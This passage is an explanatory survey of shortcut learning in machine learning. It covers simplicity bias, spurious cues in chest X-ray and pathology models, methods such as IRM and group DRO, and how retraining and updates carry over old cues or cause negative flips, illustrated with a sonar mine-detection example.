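Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early experiments had no general definition of a feature, so they relied on partly artificial images in which the features were obvious. Morwani and colleagues defined features rigorously and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Natural images rarely contain several perfect features side by side, so the extreme result probably overstates how completely an ordinary network ignores complex features.

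*Gradient starvation* is one explanation for the bias. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for what happens when the most frequent features reduce the error so much that the network learns rarer ones slowly. The shape's step fell from 0.30 to 0.057 for the same reason. A small change in the data can cause gradient starvation. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could divide the groups, the network used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly so that a straight line could divide them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. It still didn't use the vertical coordinate when they trained it for longer, applied several standard methods against overfitting or changed the optimiser.

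*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the most detailed proof so far. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training method, in which each step uses a small batch of examples. The inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The correct answer is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they match, a rule called exclusive-or, or XOR. Neither number predicts the answer by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the cue, which equals the correct answer in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. A network would be most accurate if it learned XOR, the real signal, because the cue is sometimes wrong.

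The network learns the cue first anyway. Early in training, its weights on the cue and on the signal both grow in proportion to their current size. Each step also adds a fixed amount, which is larger for the cue by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. The cue's weights therefore pull ahead exponentially fast, and soon the network's answers depend entirely on the third number. The network now has almost no error on most examples, which suppresses the growth of the weights on the signal. The theorem covers a period long enough for the same network to learn XOR if there were no cue. At the end of that period, as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong.

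The proof assumes a network with two layers, small starting weights, large batches of fresh examples and no wrong labels. It also requires $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\log d$, so that examples contradicting the cue become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a fixed share, such as the 5% in the gravel bay. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated that case with 100 numbers per input. When the share was large enough, some neurons learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps. The network also kept the cue, with different neurons handling the cue and the signal.

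They also give a simplified calculation for a single neuron that has already fitted the cue. The signal then grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

In the gravel bay, where $\lambda = 0.05$, the term $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is the remaining error of 0.095 and the logarithm is the weed's weight of 2.94. If the signal starts at 0.01, it overtakes the cue after about 18 units of training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate) at $\lambda = 0.05$, but after about 400 at $\lambda = 0.001$. A team that suspects a cue would therefore gain a lot from even a few hundred extra examples that contradict it, such as mines on bare gravel.

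Removing the cue from a trained network is harder. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, added cues to image collections, for example by blending a faint digit into the corner of each picture. They trained some blocks of layers on the altered pictures and others on clean ones, and measured how much each block contributed to the loss of accuracy. No single block accounted for the loss. The early layers contributed most to encoding the cue, while the later layers contributed most to losing the core feature. The pattern also varied between datasets and network designs, so an engineer can't count on the same repair working for every model.

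### Equal test scores, different features

Training data often do not determine which of several features a model will use. Suppose the sonar model also receives the water depth, and weed in the gravel bay grows only in the shallows, so weed and shallow water always occur together. The weights on the two features then get the same update at every step. Any two weights that add up to 2.94 give identical answers on every image from the bay, and the split depends only on the starting values, which engineers usually set at random. In the extreme case, one model relies only on weed and another only on depth. In a new bay where mines still lie in the shallows but weed grows at random, the depth model would remain 95% accurate, while the weed model would fall to 50%.

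D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training source. They argue that such models can behave very differently in use. To choose between its two models, the sonar team needs images in which weed and depth do not vary together, or a reason to think that either weed or depth will keep its relation to mines.

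### What the X-ray studies found

The best-known demonstrations outside the laboratory come from hospitals. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Many Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the pneumonia label there also included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

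The researchers trained a network on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai together. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospital systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When they tested it on one system at a time, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so much of its high combined score came from telling the two systems apart. Ranking patients by hospital system, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

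Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But covering the tokens would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each image in a sample from the NIH into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

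To check that the difference in pneumonia rates caused the poor results in Indiana, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each system. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the two systems varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
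| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model that scored worst in the internal test scored best in Indiana. This experiment is stronger evidence than the first comparison, because the hospitals in that comparison differed in many other ways. The Indiana figures are imprecise, though, because that collection included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

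A network can pick up unintended features even when all its training data come from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

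Two years later, many groups were training networks to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often with positive images from one source and negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Networks trained on these data did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler models generalised no better. Some of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but no visible signs in the lungs, which could have made the evaluation unfair. The researchers therefore also counted only the cases where a radiologist had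 seen such signs, but this did not close the gap.

The researchers then edited the images to see which features affected the model's predictions. When they swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the odds. The networks could have learned real signs of disease, because the positive images did show cloudier lungs. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021).

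DeGrave and colleagues expected data from a single region to be safer, so they also trained networks on the Spanish images, but those networks did poorly on the American set too. More careful collection may still remove some cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compared the sharpness and contrast of positive and negative images in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. It found differences in both sharpness and contrast in a widely available collection that computer scientists had assembled, but in neither for the three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three may still contain other cues that nobody tested for.

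### Whether larger models still do this

Today's *foundation models* learn from far larger and more varied collections of data, and other developers then adapt them to particular tasks. This variety has only partly broken up accidental correlations in the models that analyse tissue slides for pathology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten publicly available models and found that all of them strongly represented the medical centre that had prepared the slide. Centres stain and scan their slides differently, and the researchers could predict the centre from a model's internal representation more accurately than they could predict the type of cancer.

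A model can represent which centre an image came from without using that information in a diagnosis, so that finding alone doesn't establish a shortcut. Better evidence comes from the errors of classifiers built on these models. When they got the cancer type wrong, the mistakes could be traced to images of other cancers from the same centre.

Larger training sets seem to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 pathology models by Kömen and colleagues, in which models trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. Correcting the stain colours and adjusting the models' representations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports retraining ten models to make them depend less on the centre.

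Something similar happens in vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and are used in image search and content moderation. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluated 194 public models from 16 families for reliance on cues such as backgrounds and accompanying objects, and concluded that scaling alone is not enough to mitigate this bias. *SPELUNKA* (2026) adds the practical difficulty that nobody starts with a complete list of the correlations such a model has learned.

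Shortcuts also affect models that predict a quantity. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, trained a network to estimate the angle of a rotated digit, with each background colour linked to a particular range of angles. In a comparable classification task, the network nearly always failed once the colour no longer matched the category. With angles, its error grew gradually as the true angle moved further from the range linked to the colour. This kind of failure may be harder to notice, because many of the wrong predictions are only slightly off.

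### When an unintended feature is worth keeping

A model should not be restricted to features its designers recognise. Ilyas and colleagues, who used mislabelled photographs to show that invisible patterns can be predictive, call a feature useful if its average product with the correct answer, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$, is above zero. The weed scores 0.9 on this measure and the shape 0.6. Training a model for accuracy does not favour the features that people can see, and a team that removed all the others would discard real information.

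Some of that information is new to specialists. Doctors normally diagnose anaemia with a blood test, but Mitani and colleagues trained a network to detect it in photographs of the back of the eye (*Detection of anaemia from retinal fundus images via deep learning*, 2020). Nobody had to specify which details the network should use. If designers had limited it to signs eye doctors already used, it might have missed the useful ones.

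Training treats a discovery and a shortcut the same way. If weed agreed with the correct answer 95% of the time in every bay, the fitted weights would still be 2.94 and 1.39, and the navy would be right to use them. Restricting the model to shape would then lower its accuracy by 15 percentage points for no benefit. The difference is whether the relation holds wherever people will use the model. Data from other bays can help to determine this, as can an explanation of why the relation exists. Geometry explains why an acoustic shadow stays informative, and the team would need a comparable reason to expect mines and weed to stay together.

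In a few fields, people know in advance which information can affect the answer. Tanaka and colleagues studied models that predict which of two optimisation programs will do better on a mathematical problem. The programs use only the order of the values they compare, so the sizes cannot affect which one wins. A model that had access to the sizes explained 85% of the variation in results on ordinary test problems. When the researchers stretched the values without changing their order, the figure fell to 23%. A model that used only features unaffected by stretching explained 45% in both tests. The first model's extra accuracy on the ordinary problems came from information the programs never used, so that information could not be a real influence that people had overlooked.

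Such certainty is rare in medicine, where a successful test at another hospital doesn't prove that a model is detecting disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, and that this ability carried over to new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the original hospital and the new one, a model could do well at both by using sex, without detecting the disease in the lungs.

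Even a feature that is stable everywhere can be of little use. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube because it is easier to see. The link between the tube and the label probably holds in every hospital. But a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department has no tube yet, so the model could miss the collapsed lung in the patients who still need a diagnosis.

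## How fast retraining rewards reliance on cues that do not last

An unstable cue can be worth using if the team replaces the model soon after the cue changes. Faster retraining reduces the number of days the model relies on an outdated cue, though not how badly it performs on those days. Relying on cues that nobody expects to last can therefore improve average performance.

### Average accuracy over a retraining cycle

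In the gravel bay, a model that follows the weed is 95% accurate just after retraining, while a model that uses only shape is 80% accurate. Suppose conditions change once every 30 days, and after each update on new images the first model follows a cue that is again right 95% of the time. If weed no longer helps predict the correct answer after a change, the model's accuracy falls to 50% until the next update. If the relation mostly reverses, so that weed agrees with the correct answer only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy falls to 10%.

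Let $s$ be the share of time for which the model is stale. If the cue stops being informative, following it gives the higher average as long as $0.95(1-s) + 0.50s > 0.80$, which means

$$s < \frac{0.95 - 0.80}{0.95 - 0.50} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If the cue reverses, 0.10 replaces 0.50 and the limit falls to about 18%. With one change every 30 days, the update must arrive within 10 days if the cue stops being informative and within about 5 days if it reverses.

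| Delay before the update | Average accuracy, cue stops being informative | Average accuracy, cue reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 93.5% | 92.2% |
| 5 days | 87.5% | 80.8% |
| 6 days | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| 10 days | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| 20 days | 65.0% | 38.3% |
| Worst day, at any delay | 50% | 10% |

With six-day updates, like those that officials reported for Project AMMO, a model that relied on the weed would be more accurate over the month than one that used shape alone if the weed stopped being informative, but less accurate if the cue reversed. With one-day updates, it would be clearly more accurate in both cases. But for one day a month it would still miss half of the mines, or nine in ten after a reversal, and someone who saw only the monthly accuracy, which would be above 92%, would not notice.

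Accuracy can fall this much on real images. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected chest X-rays so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been imaged from front to back and every healthy patient from back to front. A model trained on them was 97.9% accurate while this pattern held and about 40% accurate when the researchers swapped the two directions. The pattern was perfect only because the researchers had constructed it, using 433 images.

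Whether a model's average performance or its worst period matters more depends on the use. A shop's product recommender makes thousands of small mistakes a day, but good days can make up for sales lost on bad ones, so the shop can reasonably aim for the best average. If a ship hits a mine that the model missed, good detection on the other 29 days doesn't help it. A sepsis alarm is similar, because the patients who fall ill while the model is stale are not the ones it served well earlier in the month.

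The worst period matters even more when there is an opponent, because whoever lays the mines can choose bare gravel soon after an update. If changes come every 10 days instead of every 30, a five-day delay leaves the model out of date half the time. Its average is then 72.5%, worse than using shape alone, even if the cue only stops being informative.

### Suppressing unstable features

The simplest way to weaken a temporary cue is to train on a longer history. Suppose half the training images come from the gravel bay, where weed is right 95% of the time, and half from a bay where it is right 50% of the time. In the combined data weed is right 72.5% of the time, so its weight falls from 2.94 to 0.97. Shape keeps its weight of 1.39, so the model now follows shape when the two disagree. A short training window helps a model keep up with drift, but it can also discard the images that would show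 a cue to be temporary.

Mixing isn't always enough. If weed is right 70% of the time in the second bay, the combined figure is 82.5% and the weight on weed is 1.55, so the model still follows the weed. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in the paper with the cows, keeps the two bays apart during training. It looks for a model that is the best possible in each environment at once. In practice it adds a penalty to the average loss $R_e$ in each environment $e$:

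$$\min_f \; \sum_e \Big( R_e(f) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_w R_e(w f)\big|_{w=1} \big\|^2 \Big)$$

The penalty is large if scaling the model's output $f$ up or down would reduce the loss in one of the environments. A model that relies on weed is penalized because scaling its output up would reduce the loss in the first bay, and scaling it down would reduce the loss in the second. A model that uses only shape, with a weight of 1.39, has no penalty because that weight is right in both bays. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is ordinary training on pooled data, and as $\lambda$ grows it allows less reliance on weed.

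To use IRM, the team has to know which environment each image came from, and the cue's reliability has to vary between environments. If weed predicted the label correctly 95% of the time in both training bays, the penalty would not distinguish it from a core feature. A team that retrains every month could use past months as its environments if it has kept old images with their dates.

*Group-robust training* requires more information. It divides the training examples into groups, usually one for each combination of cue and correct answer, as *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes. The images from the gravel bay form four groups, one of which is mines without weed. The weed-following model gets every object in that group wrong, while the shape-only model gets 80% right in all four. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) trains the model to reduce the loss in the worst group,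 which favours shape. To form the groups, somebody has to suspect weed in advance and mark whether it is present in every training image.

A method that needs less computation retrains only the last layer of the network, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. The team trains the whole network normally, then refits the last layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. If the network already detects both shape and weed, the last layer can learn to use only shape. This can fail if the layers below have lost the core feature, which Tsoy and Konstantinov found can happen.

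*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), the best-known test of these methods, compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including IRM and a version of group DRO. It used seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time for testing and gave every method 20 random tries at choosing its settings. After training 45,900 networks, they concluded that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best results of the alternatives. They suspected that differences in tuning had distorted earlier comparisons.

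Later publications still show no general advantage for suppression. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists accuracies of 85.5% for ordinary training, 83.5% for IRM and 84.4% for group DRO. On DomainNet, a larger collection, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists 40.9%, 33.9% and 33.3% for the same three methods. These figures seem to come largely from the same test programme, so they do not independently confirm its results. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) cites theory and experiments to support its judgement that IRM generalises poorly.

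However, most of these collections only weakly test whether a method can suppress a misleading cue. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of the seven, the domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to the labels. Their version of group DRO also used whole domains as its groups, so it received no information about any particular cue.

IRM does much better where a cue reverses. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, built a dataset much like the gravel bay. The core feature was right 75% of the time in every environment. The cue was right 95% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% in the test. Ordinary training scored 9.9% in the test and IRM scored 74.9%. The researchers chose the settings using a further environment, in which the cue was right 60% of the time. A team in the field may not have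 such an environment.

### Learning the cue again in each environment

Suppressing the weed cue lowers accuracy for as long as the weed stays informative. Eastwood and colleagues propose keeping the cue and relearning what it predicts in each new environment, without new labels. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, uses predictions from the core feature in place of those labels.

Suppose that in the new bay only 10% of objects among weed are mines. Nobody has checked any of them, but the shape classifier can label them, and it is right 80% of the time. It will mark $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 26\%$ of them as mines. That figure is too high because the classifier makes mistakes, but its error rate is known from earlier bays, so the system can correct for it. If $q$ is the share marked as mines and $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on mines and harmless objects alike, then

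$$P(\text{mine} \mid \text{weed}) = \frac{q + a - 1}{2a - 1} = \frac{0.26 + 0.80 - 1}{0.60} = 0.10$$

The system then combines the corrected weed probability with the probability from shape. It now treats weed as a sign that an object is harmless and reaches 90% accuracy, although the classifier that supplied its training labels was only 80% accurate. The full method uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled data, it approaches the best possible classifier for the new environment. A weaker core feature only increases the amount of data it needs.

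The proof assumes that somebody has separated the core feature from the unstable ones and that the core classifier gives accurate probabilities. It also assumes that the cue and the core feature are independent once the correct answer is known. If weed hid the outlines of mines, for example, the shape classifier would make more mistakes where there was weed, and the correction would be wrong.

On the dataset with the reversed cue, the method scored 89.2%, compared with 74.9% for IRM. It did almost as well (88.6%) on a second artificial dataset that broke the independence assumption, so the assumption may be stricter than necessary. The gains on more realistic images were smaller. On sketches, the method scored 71.8%, compared with 65.4% for ordinary training, but its core classifier alone scored 69.7% before the method had relearned anything. On a collection of medical images, all the methods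 performed about equally well after proper tuning.

Relearning can shorten the stale period because the system doesn't have to wait for divers to check objects, but it still needs time to collect images. When the boat moves to another bay, the crew know that conditions have changed, so the system could start with shape alone and add weed later. Its accuracy would start at 80% instead of 10%, and it would still gain from the cue afterwards. This wouldn't work if the relation changed overnight in the same bay, because nobody would know to switch the cue off.

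### Adaptation at the time of use

A model can also adapt in the field without a core feature to guide its training, by labelling the new images itself and training on those labels. This method, called *pseudo-labelling*, can help if most of the labels are right. But a model that follows a reversed cue gets most of them wrong, and training doesn't correct the errors because the labels already match the model's own answers.

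Eastwood and colleagues tested pseudo-labelling on the dataset with the reversed cue. The ordinary model's score stayed at 9.9%. The IRM model's stayed at 74.9%, so pseudo-labelling did not help it use the cue either. With real images, the ordinary model's score rose slightly on photographs, from 93.0% to 93.7%, and fell on sketches, from 65.4% to 63.1%, though the sketch results varied a good deal between runs. Pseudo-labelling may therefore help least in the environments that differ most from the training data.

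Supplying checked examples along with the input avoids self-labelling, but a handful of examples may not show that a cue is unreliable. If relying on the weed gives the right answer 95% of the time, the chance that a dozen checked images include no exception, and so no sign that the weed might mislead, is $0.95^{12}$, or about 54%. If the crew keep using the same dozen images after conditions change, the examples become outdated, as a trained model does.

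### What a retrained model inherits

Fine-tuning starts from the old parameters, so old cues can survive an update. The assumption so far, that each update replaces the old cue with a new one, is reasonable for a model trained from scratch on recent data.

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a linear model. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so if the feature is zero in all the new examples, its weight never changes. A model that codes weed as 1 and its absence as 0 could be fine-tuned in several bays without weed, pass every test there, and still treat weed as a sign of a mine the next time weed appears.

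The same thing happens in deep networks. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from cats using pictures in which people always appeared with the dogs and never with the cats, then fine-tuned it on pictures without people. When people appeared again, they still strongly affected its predictions. The researchers also found inherited cues that nobody had planted. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, associate yellow circles with tennis balls. After fine-tuning on a collection without tennis balls, they were still sensitive to yellow circles, while networks trained only on that collection were not.

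Retraining can remove a model's reliance on an old cue if the cue no longer predicts the label in the new data. In another experiment, Salman and colleagues put a yellow square on some of the dog images in the original training data, then added squares at random to the new data. Fine-tuning the whole network removed the square's effect, but retraining only the last layer did not fully do so. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, and that fairly small changes to the new data can correct them, often with almost no loss of performance.

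Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of new data matters. They trained a network on pictures in which every car carried a small patch. Adding the patch to pictures of other things changed 33.5% of the network's answers. A little more training on pictures of other objects with the patch reduced this to about 10%, while the same amount of training on the same pictures without the patch reduced it to about 25%. The researchers knew which correlation to break because they had added the patch themselves. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) claims to remove such correlations without anyone naming them first, and to outperform earlier methods on real tasks. If other researchers can reproduce that, it would remove the main practical obstacle, which is having to identify the correlation in advance.

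Reliance on a cue can also persist and build up over many updates. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on a series of image tasks in which some classes appeared mostly in colour and others mostly in grey. To measure reliance on colour, they switched correctly classified images between colour and grey and counted how many the network then got wrong. Reliance learned in the first task could persist through nine later tasks in which colour was uninformative. In a series of five tasks, reliance on colour in the last task rose with the number of earlier tasks that had the same bias.

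Inheritance of old cues was strongest in methods designed to prevent catastrophic forgetting, because these methods protect old cues along with other old knowledge. When a method changed the network more freely, training on a biased new task did more damage to performance on earlier, unbiased tasks. However, plain fine-tuning on photographs of faces did not carry a link between gender and age from one task to the next.

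Lee and colleagues then retrained the last layer on a small store of balanced images. For one method designed to reduce forgetting, using 2,000 stored images, this cut the share of answers that changed with colour from 28.0% to 16.8% and raised accuracy from 59.6% to 66.9%. On faces, the improvement was smaller and accuracy fell by about a point. Adding group DRO to another method helped more on faces, reducing the accuracy gap between men and women from 36.3 to 21.8 points, but it lowered overall accuracy from 80.2% to 75.3%. Both remedies require labels for the cue, and Lee and colleagues warn that the earlier layers may still encode the cue after the last layer is retrained.

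### The Einstellung Rigidity Index

Standard tests of models trained in sequence do not check whether they rely on spurious features, as *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) points out. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, propose a measure for this, the Einstellung Rigidity Index. *Einstellung* is the psychologists' term for a habit of thought that stops people from finding a better solution. The index compares a model that has continued training from an earlier task with one trained from scratch on the new task only. It consists of three numbers:

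$$\text{AD} = E_{\text{cont}} - E_{\text{scratch}}, \qquad \text{PD} = A_{\text{scratch}} - A_{\text{cont}}, \qquad \text{SFR} = \Delta_{\text{cont}} - \Delta_{\text{scratch}}$$

$E$ is the number of passes through the new data that a model needs to reach a chosen accuracy, $A$ is its final accuracy with the cue present, and $\Delta$ is the accuracy it loses when the experimenter covers the cue. The warning pattern is a clearly negative AD, a PD of zero or below and a positive SFR. It means the continued model learned faster and ended at least as accurate, but depends more on the cue.

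Gu and Shi trained a network on eight broad classes of small photographs, then on four new ones. Every image in two of the new classes had a magenta patch in the top left corner. They tried five ways of continuing the training, and tested each resulting network with the patch visible and with a black square covering it. On the patched classes, a network trained from scratch was 62.8% accurate with the patch visible and 60.8% with it covered, so it relied slightly on the patch. Plain fine-tuning was 60.0% accurate with the patch visible and 69.5% with it covered, so its PD was 2.8 percentage points and its SFR was −11.5. Three other methods gave similar results. The fifth, which trains on artificial images of the old classes, did much worse overall.

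The continued networks also tended to reach moderate accuracy sooner, but they didn't show the warning pattern. The patch distracted them, and Gu and Shi conclude that they had not used it as a shortcut. Some sentences in the paper give the opposite signs for PD and SFR, but its table of results supports this conclusion. The test was mild because both patched classes carried the same patch. The patch could narrow the answer to two classes but not distinguish between them, so relying on it could improve accuracy less than relying on a cue like the weed. Gu and Shi used one type of network, one artificial cue and four repetitions, so their result is weak evidence of how often rigidity occurs elsewhere.

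Someone must also suspect a cue before the index can be used, because measuring SFR requires covering that cue. For unknown cues, Gu and Shi suggest covering the few pixels that most affect the output, or replacing the background. They regard this as only a rough screening test, because covering part of an image can itself change a model's answers.

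## How an update changes behaviour it was not meant to change

An update can change a model's answers on cases that have nothing to do with the new training data. All the answers depend on the same parameters, so training that corrects one answer usually changes others. Researchers have found updates that raised average accuracy but made many previously correct answers wrong. They have also found cases where training a chatbot on a narrow task changed its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

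### Why an update is not local

The sonar model from the gravel bay has a weight of 1.39 on shape and 2.94 on weed. It gives a mine-shaped object on bare gravel a 17% chance of being a mine. Suppose a diver finds that the object is a mine, and the team takes one training step on that example with a learning rate of 1. The model's error was 0.83, so the step raises the weight on shape to 2.21 and lowers the weight on weed to 2.12. The model now gives mine-shaped objects on bare gravel a 52% chance of being mines, as the team wanted.

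The same step also lowers the predicted probability that an object among weed is a mine when it doesn't look like one, from 83% to 48%. The update included no such objects, and 83% of them in this bay are mines. The model now classifies by shape whenever the two features disagree, so its accuracy in the bay drops from 95% to 80%.

Real training uses smaller steps and many examples, but each step has the same kind of side effect. If a step trains on input $x$, the output on another input $x'$ changes by approximately

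$$f_{\theta'}(x') - f_\theta(x') \approx -\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\;\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')$$

The dot product at the end measures how much the two outputs depend on the same parameters. If it is zero, the update does not change the second output. This happens for mine-shaped objects among weed, whose probability stays at 99% because the increase in the weight on shape cancels the decrease in the weight on weed. An exact zero is unlikely in a deep network, because most inputs use many of the same parameters.

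In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google call this problem the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They apply it to input signals, training settings and the choice of data. In a system that combines several models, improving one model can make the whole system less accurate if its remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the others.

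### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on 1,000 test cases. Of these, 60 go from wrong to right and 40 go from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version loses:

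$$\text{NFR} = P(\text{new wrong} \mid \text{old right}) = \frac{40}{900} \approx 4.4\%$$

The two accuracy figures do not determine this rate. Accuracy would also have risen to 92% with 20 gains and no losses, or with 100 gains and 80 losses. In the example, the new version makes 80 mistakes, half of them on cases where users had learned to trust the model.

That matters to people who have learned when to check the model. A sailor might know exactly which kinds of image the old version gets wrong and check those 100 images herself, so that she and the model together make no mistakes. After the update she checks the same 100 and corrects the 40 mistakes that remain there, but she trusts the model on the other 900, where it makes 40 new ones. The team's accuracy falls from 100% to 96%, even though the model's has risen by two points. Bansal and colleagues studied this problem in human-AI teams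 in 2019. The sailor can eventually learn the new version's weaknesses, but she may not have long enough if the navy updates the model every six days.

Other programs can depend on a model's errors too. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that takes in a badly calibrated signal and learns to compensate. When somebody corrects the signal, the compensation becomes an error. For example, if the sonar model always overstated its probabilities, a route planner trained on them would have learned to discount them, and after a correction it would underestimate the danger from real mines. The team that makes the correction often doesn't know that such a program exists, because other groups can read a model's outputs from shared files without telling anyone.

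Replacing a language model can cause similar trouble for the applications built on it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications that had to change models, and human reviewers found silent failures in 14 of 180 cases. One application answered "Golden Retriever" whatever breed of dog it was asked to identify, because its error-handling code hid the fact that the old model was gone. Even a planned move takes work. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio first took a couple of months to adapt its prompts (the written instructions sent to the model) to a new version. A more structured process later reduced this to a couple of weeks.

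An update can also weaken a model's resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these losses robustness negative flips. An ordinary accuracy test would miss them because it contains no such inputs.

### Training a new version to keep old answers

One way to limit the damage is to train the new model to imitate the old one, a technique called distillation. This reduces *churn*, the share of answers that change in either direction, but it also preserves the old model's mistakes. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, therefore proposed focal distillation, which gives more weight to the examples that the old model got right. In simplified form, training minimises

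$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,w_i\,D\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two models' outputs and $w_i$ is larger if the old model was right. They also found that imitating an ensemble of several networks reduced negative flips further without affecting the new model's accuracy, although somebody has to train all of those networks.

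A larger $\lambda$ keeps more old answers but leaves the model less free to learn from new data. Like methods against catastrophic forgetting, it can also preserve old cues such as the weed. Some teams might prefer a strict limit on the negative flip rate, the share of answers that an update changes from right to wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes work by Xie and colleagues that sets such a limit, which can be zero, and then approximates it with a distillation penalty during training.

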